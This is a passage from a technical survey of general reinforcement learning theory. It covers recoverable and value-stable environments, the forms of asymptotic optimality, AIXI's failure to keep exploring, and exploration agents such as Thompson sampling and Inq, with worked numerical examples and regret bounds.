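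Value-stability doesn't require that anything in the environment be reversible. The environment where the agent can rest at its level or climb but never go back down is value-stable, although no two levels communicate. Suppose B rests for i steps at each level i before climbing. After 10,000 steps, B is at about level 140. If A has rested at level 1 all this time, A needs about 140 climbs to catch up, and after k steps it needs about √(2k). If A has climbed further than B, A earns more than B.

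Ryabko and Hutter construct another example with infinitely many slot-machine arms, numbered from 0. Playing arm i gives reward 1 with a fixed probability δᵢ and reward 0 otherwise. The agent starts at arm 0 and can play the current arm, move up one arm, or jump back to arm 0. Moving and jumping give no reward. The best average reward is the supremum of the δᵢ. If no single arm attains it, an informed agent can still approach it as B does in the environment with levels. In general, no POMDP with finitely many states can represent this environment.

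An informed agent can also climb slowly enough that it is never above arm √t at step t. Suppose B follows such a plan, while A has spent all k steps climbing. A can reach B's arm with one jump to arm 0 and at most √k moves up, which is at most 101 moves when k = 10,000. (The papers mistakenly swap the two actions at this point.) The environment is therefore value-stable with a charge of order √k, whatever the values of δᵢ.

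The 2008 paper then changes one rule so that the agent can go down only one arm at a time. Suppose arm 0 always gives a reward of 1 and all other arms give 0. An agent that has climbed for n steps must then descend for n steps before it receives any reward. It can always get back to an average of 1 in the limit, so the environment is recoverable, but the time needed to recover is proportional to the length of the mistake. An agent that receives 1 for n steps, climbs for n and descends for n has an average of 1/3 when it returns. If it keeps making detours as long as its whole past, its average never converges to 1.

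### Two theorems for countable classes

Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, meaning one whose average reward converges to V\* with probability 1 in every environment of the class. Hutter's definition of self-optimizing is slightly different, because it compares expected averages with the best plan for each finite lifespan. If the best average over m steps also tends to V\* in every environment, Hutter's theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal agent for the class is self-optimizing too.

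The 2008 paper adds that for any countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy attains the best upper average reward in every environment in the class. The agent's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but may fall far below it in between.

### Alternating between exploitation and tests

The proof for value-stable environments constructs a policy. Suppose first that all the environments in the class are deterministic. The agent goes through a list in which every environment appears infinitely often and picks one consistent with its history as its working hypothesis. It then follows a policy that is optimal for that environment until its average reward is close to V\* for that environment.

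The agent then picks a rival, meaning another environment that fits its history and has a higher V\*, and acts for a while as if the rival were true. It doesn't need to test environments with a lower V\*, because if one of them were true, the agent could not reach the average that its working hypothesis predicts, and so would discard the hypothesis.

If the rewards fall short of what the rival predicts, the agent rules the rival out and picks another. Otherwise, it returns to the working hypothesis, gets closer to the optimum than before, and later tests the same rival with a smaller tolerance. It can't alternate between the same two environments forever. A test that begins at step k may last until step 3k, long enough to change the agent's overall average. If the working hypothesis predicts 0.5 and the rival 0.9, a successful test raises the average from 0.5 to about (0.5 + 2 · 0.9)/3 ≈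 0.77. If the working hypothesis is true, no policy can have an upper average above 0.5, so the average can rise this way only finitely many times.

After finitely many eliminations, the agent's working hypothesis is the true environment or one that its history can't distinguish from it. But if there are infinitely many alternative environments, the agent never stops testing. Its average reward then converges to the optimum only if the reward lost to a test becomes negligible relative to the time elapsed. The proof uses o(k) recovery to establish this.

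Suppose the true environment allows an average of 0.5, the rival predicts 0.9, and both have a recovery charge of √k. At step 10,000 the agent starts a test and receives nothing. Even if the rival were true, the agent might still be losing reward because of its earlier actions, so it can't reject the rival until its total reward during the test is more than 100 units below the rival's prediction. Ignoring the εn term, this takes about 111 steps, in which the agent gives up about 56 units of reward. The agent may lose about another 100 units while getting back to the optimal level in the true environment. Altogether, the test lowers the average by at most about 0.016. The same calculation at step 1,000,000 gives 0.0016.

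If the rival's recovery charge were k instead, the agent would have to wait about 11,111 steps before rejecting the rival, and its average would fall from 0.5 to about 0.24. A test at step 1,000,000 would lower the average just as much, so waiting longer between tests would not help.

In the stochastic case, a history rarely rules out an environment completely. The agent therefore keeps an environment ν under consideration as long as

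ν(h)/ξ(h) ≥ 2^(−s),

where ξ is the Bayes mixture of the class and s is a counter that goes up whenever the agent has to replace its working hypothesis or has no candidates left. With probability 1, the ratio for the true environment stays above some positive number, for the same reason that the posterior weight of the truth does in Hutter's proof. For a false environment that keeps failing its tests, the ratio goes to zero. If an unlucky start makes the agent drop the true environment, the falling threshold eventually brings it back.

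The policy for recoverable environments is simpler. It repeatedly cycles through the class, and during each environment's turn it follows a policy that attains the best upper average in that environment. It moves on when its running average is close enough to that value or when the likelihood ratio falls below the current threshold. It tries the true environment infinitely often, each time with a smaller tolerance, but nothing limits how much reward it loses during the other turns.

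### When recovery costs k

The requirement that the recovery loss be o(k) can't be relaxed to allow a loss of k. Ryabko and Hutter prove this with a countable class of deterministic environments. Their rewards are halved here to lie between 0 and 1. In every environment, action a gives reward 0.5. In environment 0, action b always gives 0. In environment s, for s = 1, 2, 3, ..., action b gives 1 if the agent has taken a at least s times and has, at some point, taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. Otherwise b gives 0.

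The best average reward is 0.5 in environment 0 and 1 in all the others, and it always remains attainable. After k steps the agent has taken action a at most k times, so apart from a fixed delay that depends on s, taking b just over k times in a row brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Recovery thus takes about k steps.

Suppose that some policy is self-optimizing in environments 1, 2, 3 and so on. In environment s it must eventually receive a reward of 1. Until then it sees exactly what it would see in environment 0, so it acts the same way in both. In environment 0 it therefore also takes a at least s times and then takes b more times in a row than it has taken a. At the end of that run, fewer than half of its actions have been a, so its average reward is below 0.25. This is true for every s, so the average falls below 0.25 infinitely often, although an agent that always took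 a would average 0.5.

For example, an agent that has taken action a 1,000 times must take action b 1,001 times in a row to run a test. If the test fails, its average is about 0.25, and it has ruled out only environments 1 to 1,000. To raise its average to 0.495, it must take action a 98,099 more times. The next test then requires 99,100 b's in a row and lowers the average to about 0.25 again. Every environment in the class is recoverable, so some policy attains the best upper average in all of them. In environment 0, this agent is on course for an upper average of 0.5 but a lower average of only about 0.25.

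The same class shows that φ must not depend on the history, not even on its length. If this dependence were allowed, one could set d to zero and let φ be 1 for as long as the recovery takes. All the environments would then meet the altered condition, but the class would still have no self-optimizing policy.

### Conditions that are sufficient but not necessary

The theorem also fails if the class of environments can be uncountable. For every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, consider the environment in which the agent has to guess the next symbol and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Each of these environments is value-stable, because an agent that knows the sequence can guess correctly at once. But for every deterministic policy, there is a sequence that differs from the policy's guess at every step, so the policy always earns 0, while an agent that knows the sequence can earn 1 at every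 step.

Value-stability is not necessary either. If we remove environment 0 from the counterexample, the agent can keep making longer tests until b gives reward 1, and then take b forever. This policy is self-optimizing in all the remaining environments, although none of them is value-stable.

The infinitely many arms with one-step descent provide a less artificial example. Suppose that in round j an agent plays each of the arms 0 to j for j² steps, returns to the arm that did best, and plays it for 2^j steps. After exploring in round 30, it has spent about 0.02 per cent of its time on exploration and travel, and this share goes to zero. Its average reward converges to the supremum of the δᵢ, whatever their values, so it is self-optimizing in an uncountable class that includes environments that aren't value-stable. Value-stability requires recovery with little loss of reward from every history,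 including a climb of a million arms that no sensible learner would make. In the counterexample, going slowly doesn't help, because every reward the agent collects from *a* makes the next test longer.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008) left open when the class can be uncountable and whether any meaningful condition is both necessary and sufficient. They noted that the second question was unsolved even for sequence prediction. In *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, Ryabko (2009) answered it for sequence prediction under a strict standard, which requires the predictor's probabilities for all future events, however distant, to converge to the true ones. A predictor for a class exists under this standard if and only if the class is separable, meaning that it has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every process in the class. If predictions only have to be good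 one step ahead and on average, separability is sufficient but not necessary.

Under both standards, if some predictor works for a class, so does a Bayes mixture of countably many members of that class. Ryabko left open whether the same is true of learners whose actions affect their environment. More than a decade later, Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, saw no reason to expect the results on prediction to carry over, because an active learner also faces traps and has to explore. The book refers to the 2008 paper for possible solutions to the problem of traps, so both problems seem to have still been open in 2020.

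Some work allows uncountable classes if they have enough structure. For example, UCRL2's regret bound covers finite ergodic MDPs. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the agent doesn't know what the states are. It has a finite list of functions that map histories to states, and at least one of them makes the environment a weakly communicating MDP with unknown transition probabilities. The regret is of order T^(2/3), so the average regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/3). *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) studies the same problem and also requires each function to have finitely many states. These environments can depend on the whole history, but only through a finite summary of it.

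Other results give up recoverability and change the standard of optimality. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, regard the condition in the 2008 theorems as restrictive. They prove that an optimistic agent eventually does well in any finite or compact class, as measured by discounted reward against the best policy from the agent's own history. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that, for any class of N environments, is near-optimal at all but about N log² N time steps. For infinite classes, they find that compactness is a key criterion for the existence of such a uniform bound. Near-optimal can't mean close to the reward of an agent that knew the environment from the start, because a finite class may consist of heaven and hell.

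### A guarantee for environments with traps

Ryabko and Hutter also study the average reward an agent can secure when mistakes may be permanent. Let V\*(h) be the best average still attainable with certainty after history h. They assume that V\*(h) exists for every history, which again excludes environments where a coin toss decides between heaven and hell. The worst-case value W is the infimum of V\*(h) over all histories, so this average remains attainable whatever the agent has done.

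An environment is worst-case value-stable if it satisfies the inequality above with reference rewards r\*ᵢ that average W instead of V\*. For any countable class of such environments, there is a policy whose lower average is at least W in each of them. If we only require the upper average to be at least the corresponding worst-case value, we need no condition on the speed of recovery. The paper describes how to adapt the earlier proofs to these results but doesn't give the new proofs in full.

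Suppose that state 2 of the two-state MDP gives a reward of 0.9 and that the action "quit" leads permanently to a room with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. W is then 0.5. The theorem guarantees that an agent that quits will find the right lever and use it almost all the time, because choosing the wrong lever is a mistake it can correct. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent won't quit.

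In the heaven-and-hell environments W is 0, so every policy meets the guarantee. The bound can also be far too low for an agent that has been lucky. An agent that hasn't quit can still earn 0.9 per step, but the theorem guarantees it only 0.5, because W accounts for traps the agent has never entered.

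## Asymptotic optimality in all computable environments

Ryabko and Hutter's guarantee for environments with traps uses the same benchmark for every agent, the worst-case value W, whereas the benchmark for asymptotic optimality depends on the agent's own history. In the two-lever example, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually earn close to 0.9 per step if it never quits and close to 0.5 if it does.

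A trapped agent can still count as optimal, so a proof of asymptotic optimality needs no assumption about which states remain reachable. Such a proof can cover any countable class of environments, including all computable ones. It must still show that the agent learns enough about its remaining options, which is difficult even without traps.

### Four forms of convergence

Let Xₜ be the gap V_opt(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) at step t. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is random because the history h depends on chance. Leike distinguishes four ways in which it can go to zero:

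| Form of asymptotic optimality | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | Xₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| Weak | (X₁ + … + Xₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | E[Xₜ] → 0 |
| In probability | P(Xₜ > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0 |

The strong form implies the other three. The last two are equivalent, because a quantity between 0 and 1 satisfies

ε · P(Xₜ > ε) ≤ E[Xₜ] ≤ ε + P(Xₜ > ε).

The weak form and the form in mean don't imply each other. If the gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the running average goes to zero (it is 0.01 after 1,000 steps), but the expected gap is 1 at every power of two. Conversely, divide time into blocks that double in length, and let the gap be 1 throughout block n with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap goes to zero. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so with probability 1 the gap is 1 throughout infinitely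 many blocks, and at the end of each of these the running average is at least about 1/2.

Asymptotic optimality in mean and weak asymptotic optimality both allow an agent to make infinitely many serious mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a serious mistake at time t to approach zero as t grows, and weak optimality requires the fraction of time spent on such mistakes to approach zero.

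### Why a deterministic agent can't be strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. A family of environments similar to one in Leike's thesis shows why.

There are two actions, b, which always gives a reward of 1/4, and a, which gives 0. In environment k, an unbroken run of a's that starts at step k or later leads to a reward of 1 forever if it lasts long enough to cover half of the discount weight that remained when it began. This takes 69 steps with a geometric discount of 0.99, and about t steps with γₜ = 1/t² for a run that starts at step t. In one further environment, the locked one, no run of a's leads to the reward of 1.

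From step k on, the optimal value in environment k is about 1/2, while an agent that always takes b gets 1/4. If a deterministic policy completes infinitely many runs in the locked environment, it is about to give up half of its remaining value at the start of each one, so the gap at those times is at least 1/8. If it completes only finitely many, we can choose k later than the start of the last one. In environment k the policy then receives the same percepts, takes the same actions and never completes a run that counts, so its gap stays at about 1/4. The policy therefore fails in at least one of the two environments. Kim and Lee cite the 2011 theorem in a stronger form: for any fixed level below 1/4, no deterministic policy can guarantee that the gap eventually stays below that level.

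No environment in this family has a trap, since the agent can return to b or begin a new run at any time. The deterministic policy fails because its loss is already certain at the start of a run.

Random choices can avoid this. Let the agent take action a at each step t with probability 1/ln t, independently of its earlier choices. With a bounded horizon, its expected loss from future exploration goes to zero, even in the middle of a run, because having started a run doesn't make it more likely to continue. The sum of (1/ln t)ⁿ over all t is still infinite for every fixed n, so with probability 1, runs of every fixed length occur infinitely often. This fails if the required runs lengthen quickly, for example in proportion to √t.

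A horizon that grows in proportion to t also rules out weak optimality for deterministic policies. Under γₜ = 1/t², a run that starts at step t lasts until about step 2t. At each step s in between, the gap in the locked environment is at least ¼(1 − s/(2t)), which averages 1/16 over the run. The run makes up half of all steps so far, so the running average is at least 1/32 when it ends. Lattimore's thesis, *Theory of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013), shows more generally that if the horizon Hₜ(ε) does not become negligible relative to t for every ε, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments.

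### Why AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau proved a stronger negative result for AIXI. In some computable environment, the gap of a Bayes-optimal agent for the computable class eventually stays at 1/2, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in any of the four senses.

The proof, as Leike presents it, starts with an environment in which staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step. An exploratory action leads into a corridor that gives no reward for an effective horizon, Hₜ(1/t), before the agent returns to the start. Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. Each time it entered at step t, its true value would be at most 1/t. A Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate along its own history, so the value it expects in the mixture would also go to zero at these steps.

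But the environment is deterministic and nothing contradicts it, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Staying put is therefore always worth at least w/2 in the mixture. With w = 0.001, AIXI will not enter the corridor once it expects less than 0.0005 from doing so, so it enters only finitely often.

A second environment behaves like the first until AIXI's last visit to the corridor. After that, the corridor leads to a reward of 1 forever. Because AIXI never returns, it keeps collecting 1/2 while a value close to 1 remains available. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect.

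The bandit player who gave up on a good arm had a similar problem, but a growing horizon would have led that player to try the arm again. A growing horizon doesn't help here because the corridor lengthens with it.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result leaves open whether AIXI does well in simpler environments, such as bandits or ergodic MDPs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this depends on its prior. For any computable policy π, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as π's value stays above some small ε.

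The construction adds one environment to an ordinary mixture ξ. This environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

After normalization, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so these weights never change. Following π has the same value in ξ′ as in ξ, which is more than ε by assumption. Deviating has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π and never collects the evidence that would refute ν.

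Suppose ε is 0.05 and π is a lazy policy that earns 0.1 per step. The agent puts a weight of 0.952 on hell after any deviation. Even if deviating earned a reward of 1 forever under ξ, it would be worth only 0.048, so the agent stays with π. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It is a legitimate prior for AIXI because π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below, so ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments. In Solomonoff's theory of sequence prediction, changing the universal computer that defines the prior changes the number of errors only by a constant, but no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

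The result depends on the hell in ν, as we can see by replacing it with a temporary punishment. Suppose the environment gives reward 0 for 459 steps after the agent leaves and reward 1 from then on. Under a geometric discount of 0.99, the rewards after the punishment carry only about 1 per cent of the weight. Leaving is then worth 0.048 + 0.952 · 0.0099, or about 0.057, and the agent still stays. Under γₜ = 1/t², the rewards after the punishment carry a share t/(t + 459) of the weight, and leaving is worth more than 0.1 from step 27 on.

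A dogmatic prior works only if the punishment outlasts the agent's horizon. A permanent trap meets this condition under every discount function. With a bounded horizon, a long detour is enough, and Leike notes that a similar prior can lock in a Bayes-optimal agent even when its class consists of ergodic finite MDPs. With a growing horizon, Hutter's theorem for countable classes of ergodic finite MDPs rules out such priors because it holds for all positive prior weights.

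Traps also make Pareto optimality trivial. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal in any class of environments that contains AIXI's class. If a rival policy does better than a policy π in some environment, the class also contains an environment that sends π to heaven and the rival to hell at the first point where they act differently.

### Ways to keep exploring

Leike points out that a Bayes-optimal agent would learn enough if a sufficiently curious policy had produced its history. To explore for a while and then switch to Bayes-optimal behaviour, however, an agent would have to know when its value was close enough to the optimum, which it can't check without knowing the true environment. The agents below therefore never permanently stop exploring, except the optimistic agent, which can stop because its environment class is finite.

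| Agent | Form of optimality | Condition on the discount | When it explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | in mean | none | when a randomly drawn environment calls for it |
| BayesExp | weak | horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than t | when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount |
| Inq | strong | bounded horizon | with a probability that depends on what it expects to learn |
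| Optimistic agent, finite deterministic class | strong | none | when the most promising environment calls for it |
| AIQI | strong, up to ε | geometric, or faster decay | at random, at a constant rate |

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent samples an environment ρ from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, Hₜ(εₜ), and then samples again. The tolerances εₜ go to zero. The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment μ.

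The environments the agent draws fall into three groups. Those in the first have an optimal policy that is also good in μ, so drawing them does no harm. Those in the second predict more reward than the agent can get in μ, and the agent learns from the shortfall. Those in the third predict too little reward, and the agent may learn nothing by following their optimal policies. But the agent also draws environments from the first group, including μ itself, and then earns more than the third group predicted.

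This reasoning is enough for deterministic environments. In random environments, bad luck can look like disappointment, so the proof instead measures how far predictions differ. The proof has four steps.

1. The posterior weights converge. Eventually a finite set of environments, including μ, carries almost all the weight, and none of their weights ever falls below some positive number w.

2. The environments that still carry weight come to agree, in their predictions, about what happens under the agent's own policy.

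3. The agent follows the optimal policy of any environment in the finite set with probability at least w² over the next horizon. (The square allows for a new draw before the horizon ends.) If two environments disagreed by d about the results of that policy, they would disagree by at least w²d about the agent's own. Agreement on the agent's behaviour therefore forces agreement on each candidate's optimal policy.

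4. If μ and the drawn environment ρ differ by at most 3β in the values they give to both optimal policies, then

V(π_μ, μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ρ) + 3β ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) + 3β ≤ V(π_ρ, μ) + 6β.

The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. So the policy the agent follows is within 6β of the optimum with probability approaching 1.

The third step fails for AIXI, which may give no probability to the policy that would reveal its error. This step also makes the argument slow. For example, if w is 0.1, an accuracy of 0.01 for each candidate's policy requires an accuracy of 0.0001 for the agent's own behaviour.

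Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows the policy for one sampled environment for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues give an example with geometric discounting, where staying in the start state pays 1/2 and taking action a twice may lead to a better reward after some unknown step k. In the true environment it never does, but the agent still has to try it infinitely often, since environments with a later k always remain possible. After the first a, the best action is to turn back, but the agent takes a second a because that is optimal in the environment it sampled. Its value at that step is below the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99 and does not shrink over time. The environments in this example are weakly communicating, so traps aren't the cause. Leike and colleagues expect that sampling a new environment at every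 step would give strong asymptotic optimality, under strong assumptions about the discount.

### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) counts Thompson sampling among the weakly optimal agents, but the 2016 paper proves only optimality in mean. It explicitly leaves weak optimality open, as does Leike's thesis of the same year.

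Optimality in mean implies something close to weak optimality. If the expected gap goes to zero, so does the expected running average of the gap, and the running average then converges to zero in probability. Weak optimality requires convergence with probability 1, which doesn't follow, as the example with blocks of doubling length shows.

For a horizon that grows in proportion to t, the answer is no. Take γₜ = 1/t² and the family with runs of action a, and suppose the locked environment is the true one. After every completed run, all environments with a later k are still possible, and their posterior weights are at least their prior weights. After step k, each new draw by Thompson sampling therefore selects environment k with probability at least its prior weight, until a run refutes that environment. When Thompson sampling draws such an environment, it begins a run at once, and once εₜ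 is below 1/2, its horizon is long enough to complete the run. With probability 1 it therefore completes infinitely many runs, and each time the running average of the gap rises again to at least 1/32. The example doesn't settle the question for horizons that grow more slowly than t.

### Performance before the limit

These results don't show how well an agent does in a realistic lifetime. Leike and colleagues give an example where Thompson sampling does much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. There are n possible bandits, each with n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. If ε is small, a Bayes-optimal agent with a geometric discount always pulls arm 1, while Thompson sampling tries about n/2 arms before it finds the one that gives 1. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent loses about 1 unit of reward over the first 1,000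 steps, and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

Thompson sampling can also act almost exactly like AIXI. AIXI's environment class contains its own Bayes mixture, and a prior may give that mixture a weight of 0.999. This weight doesn't change as data come in, so the agent follows AIXI's policy in about 999 of every 1,000 phases. It is still asymptotically optimal in mean because in the remaining phases it follows the optimal policy for some other environment sampled from the posterior.

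The gridworld experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms: Survey and Experiments* (John Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) suggested the same conclusion. Simplified versions of these agents had to find a reward dispenser hidden on a small grid, and Thompson sampling generally did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. It picked one possible location, walked there and stayed until its planning horizon ended before trying another. If the location was too far away for its short-sighted planner, it made no useful progress. These results concern crude approximations over short runs and don't bear on the theorems.

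### Exploring for information: BayesExp and Inq

Lattimore and Hutter had already found a weakly optimal agent in 2011, for countable classes of deterministic environments. It acts on the simplest environment that fits its history and explores in bursts of random moves. Lattimore's BayesExp extends the result to stochastic environments. It normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but explores when some plan would give it more than εₜ information about which environment it is in. It then follows the most informative plan for one effective horizon.

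This rule limits exploration because there is only so much to learn. In a class of 1,000 equally likely environments, the total expected information gain is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. On average over the class, the agent can then have at most 6.9/εₜ exploration phases by step t, each no longer than Hₜ(εₜ). For the share of time spent exploring to vanish,

Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ

has to grow more slowly than t, and this is the condition in the theorem that Leike reports. With the discount e^(−√t)/√t and εₜ = t^(−1/4), the bound is 64 per cent of the first 10⁸ steps and about 10 per cent of the first 10¹² steps.

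BayesExp seeks any information about its environment, whether or not it could lead to reward. It eventually predicts the results of policies it doesn't follow, whereas Thompson sampling explores only what would be optimal in some candidate environment. Both have to investigate traps that might hide something valuable, and doing so is often fatal.

When the paper on Thompson sampling appeared, nobody knew whether any policy, even a stochastic one, could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that one can if the horizon is bounded. Their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. It considers expeditions of every length, but decides at each step whether to continue one. As the expected information gain goes to zero, so does the probability of exploring at the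 next step, even in the middle of an expedition. Inq therefore avoids the commitment that keeps Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal.

### Optimistic agents

Optimism works in general environments much as it does in UCRL2. Sunehag and Hutter's agent picks the environment with the highest optimal value among those consistent with its history, and follows the optimal policy for it until an observation contradicts that environment.

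In a finite class of N deterministic environments, observations can contradict the agent's chosen environment at most N − 1 times. After the last contradiction, the agent receives exactly the rewards its chosen environment predicted. The true environment was also a candidate and its optimal value was no higher, so the gap is zero from then on. The policy can be deterministic without violating the 2011 theorem because the agent eventually has nothing left to test in a finite class. In random environments, the agent discards a candidate when its likelihood falls too far below that of the most likely one, which carries a small risk of discarding the true environment.

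An optimistic agent can fail when the class is infinite. In the family with runs of action a, suppose again that the true environment is the locked one. By the time the agent has completed one run, the start steps k of further environments have passed, and each of these would yield 1/2 instead of 1/4. An optimistic agent that considers all of them at once therefore starts a new run as soon as each one ends, and earns nothing for the rest of its life. Sunehag and Hutter's later work handles countable classes by letting the set of candidate environments grow over time.

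### An agent without a model of its environment

All these agents choose actions by planning in one or more candidate environments. Kim and Lee show that planning isn't necessary. Their agent AIQI acts randomly with probability τ and otherwise chooses the action with the highest predicted discounted reward over the next H steps. For any ε > 0 and suitable settings, its gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1.

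The proof has to get from good predictions about one policy to a policy that is nearly the best of all. AIQI's predictions become accurate along its own history. Since it takes each of A actions with probability at least τ/A, they also become accurate for any short sequence of actions that it might try. It then nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will behave afterwards. Kim and Lee write δ₁ for what it loses at a single step by this measure, and show that the full gap is at most

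γᴸ + Σ γˡ · E[δ₁ at step t + l],

where the sum runs over the next L steps and the expectation follows a particular comparison policy. The first term is small if L is large. The others are small because the predictions are good, except for a part proportional to τ, which never vanishes because the agent never stops acting at random.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, for example, the theorem requires a random action at most once in 10,000 steps, predictions 917 steps ahead, and at least 10,000 levels of predicted reward. The agent learns the outcome of a prediction only after those 917 steps, so it cycles through at least 1,307 separate predictors.

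Its exploration is also undirected. In the family with runs of action a, it may have to take a 69 times in a row by chance. With two actions, the probability of this from random moves alone is about 10⁻²⁹⁷ per attempt, though an asymptotic theorem only requires it to be positive. A constant rate of random actions is no longer enough when the required runs keep getting longer, and Kim and Lee extend their result only to discounts that decay faster than geometrically.

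The other main assumption is that AIQI's predictors have a grain of truth, which reflective oracles can supply in theory. Kim and Lee assume nothing about ergodicity or recovery from mistakes.

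## From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret through recoverability

An asymptotically optimal agent can still have high regret, because its own history may have put most of the reward out of reach. Bounding the regret requires assuming that an agent's prospects eventually become nearly the same whatever its past. Leike and colleagues formalized this assumption for discounted reward in 2016.

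### Recoverability for discounted reward

Let π_ν be the optimal discounted policy for environment ν, and let h be the history before step t. The environment is recoverable in the discounted sense if

δₜ = sup over π of | E[V_opt(ν, h) under π_ν] − E[V_opt(ν, h) under π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

δₜ compares two agents that both act optimally from step t on, one that followed π_ν for the first t − 1 steps and one that followed some other policy π. Since V_opt appears in both terms, the agents differ only in their pasts, and δₜ is the largest difference that any past can make to the expected value at step t. The worst policy may differ for each t, so δₜ also covers an agent that behaved well for a long time and made its mistake just before step t.

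In the heaven and hell example, δₜ is 1 at every step after the first. In the version of the "quit" example where staying gives a reward of 0.9 and the absorbing state gives 0, δₜ never falls below 0.9.

The definition compares expected values, so an environment can satisfy it despite a permanent loss that no policy could have influenced. If a coin toss at the start decides whether all rewards are 1 or 0, both expectations are 1/2 and δₜ is 0. This environment is not, however, recoverable in Ryabko and Hutter's average-reward sense.

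### What a repair costs

Consider an MDP where the agent earns 1 per step in a good state, but one action there takes it to a place from which it needs 10 steps without reward to return. An agent that makes this mistake just before step t loses the discount weight of those 10 steps, so

δₜ = 1 − Γₜ₊₁₀/Γₜ.

| Discount γₜ | Loss at t = 10,000 | Loss at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 0.096 | 0.096 |
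| e^(−√t)/√t | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| 1/t² | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Under the geometric discount the loss never shrinks, so the MDP is not recoverable. Under the other two discounts it is.

The same reasoning covers every weakly communicating finite MDP. Let g be its optimal gain and H the span of its bias. Over n steps, no policy has an expected total reward above ng + H from any state, and a policy with the best average reward gets at least ng − H. If the discount weights decrease, every optimal value at step t is therefore within H · γₜ/Γₜ of g. Hutter calls Γₜ/γₜ the quasi-horizon. It is 100 for γₜ = 0.99ᵗ, about 2√t for γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t and about t for γₜ = 1/t². If the quasi-horizon grows without limit, all the optimal values converge to g and the MDP is recoverable.

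Leike and colleagues claim this more generally for weakly communicating POMDPs with finitely many states, provided that the effective horizon grows. They give no proof, and the argument for MDPs doesn't directly apply, because the value in a POMDP depends on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, and there can be infinitely many such beliefs. The claim is plausible, since an agent in a connected POMDP can use random play as an approximate reset.

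With a geometric discount, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery over time. A bandit meets this requirement because every arm is available at every step. The two-state MDP with rewards of 0.4 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 fails it because, when γ is 0.99, being in state 1 lowers the value by 0.006 regardless of the time step.

That loss is harmless, because the agent still moves to state 2, but longer repairs can cause linear regret even in a communicating MDP. Suppose that room A gives a reward of 0.5 per step, room B gives 0.6, and the corridor between them takes 100 steps to cross and gives no reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent in room A values moving at 0.6 · 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22 and staying at 0.5. It therefore stays and loses 0.1 per step forever, even though it knows the environment perfectly. Under the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the optimal policy leaves room A at about step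 76,000, when its horizon has grown long enough to make the crossing worthwhile. Its regret then levels off at about 7,600.

### The theorem

Leike and colleagues prove that the regret Rₘ(π, μ) grows more slowly than m if three conditions hold:

- The policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean in μ.
- The environment μ is recoverable in the discounted sense.
- The discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon Hₜ(ε) grows more slowly than t for every ε > 0.

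Both 0.99ᵗ and e^(−√t)/√t meet the last condition.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in the class. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues conclude in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

The theorem requires only the true environment to be recoverable, so the other environments that the agent considers possible may be full of traps. Thompson sampling over all computable environments therefore has sublinear regret whenever the true one is recoverable, even though its class includes heaven and hell. Hutter's theorem for Bayes mixtures gives AIXI no such guarantee.

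### Why different pasts lead to similar rewards

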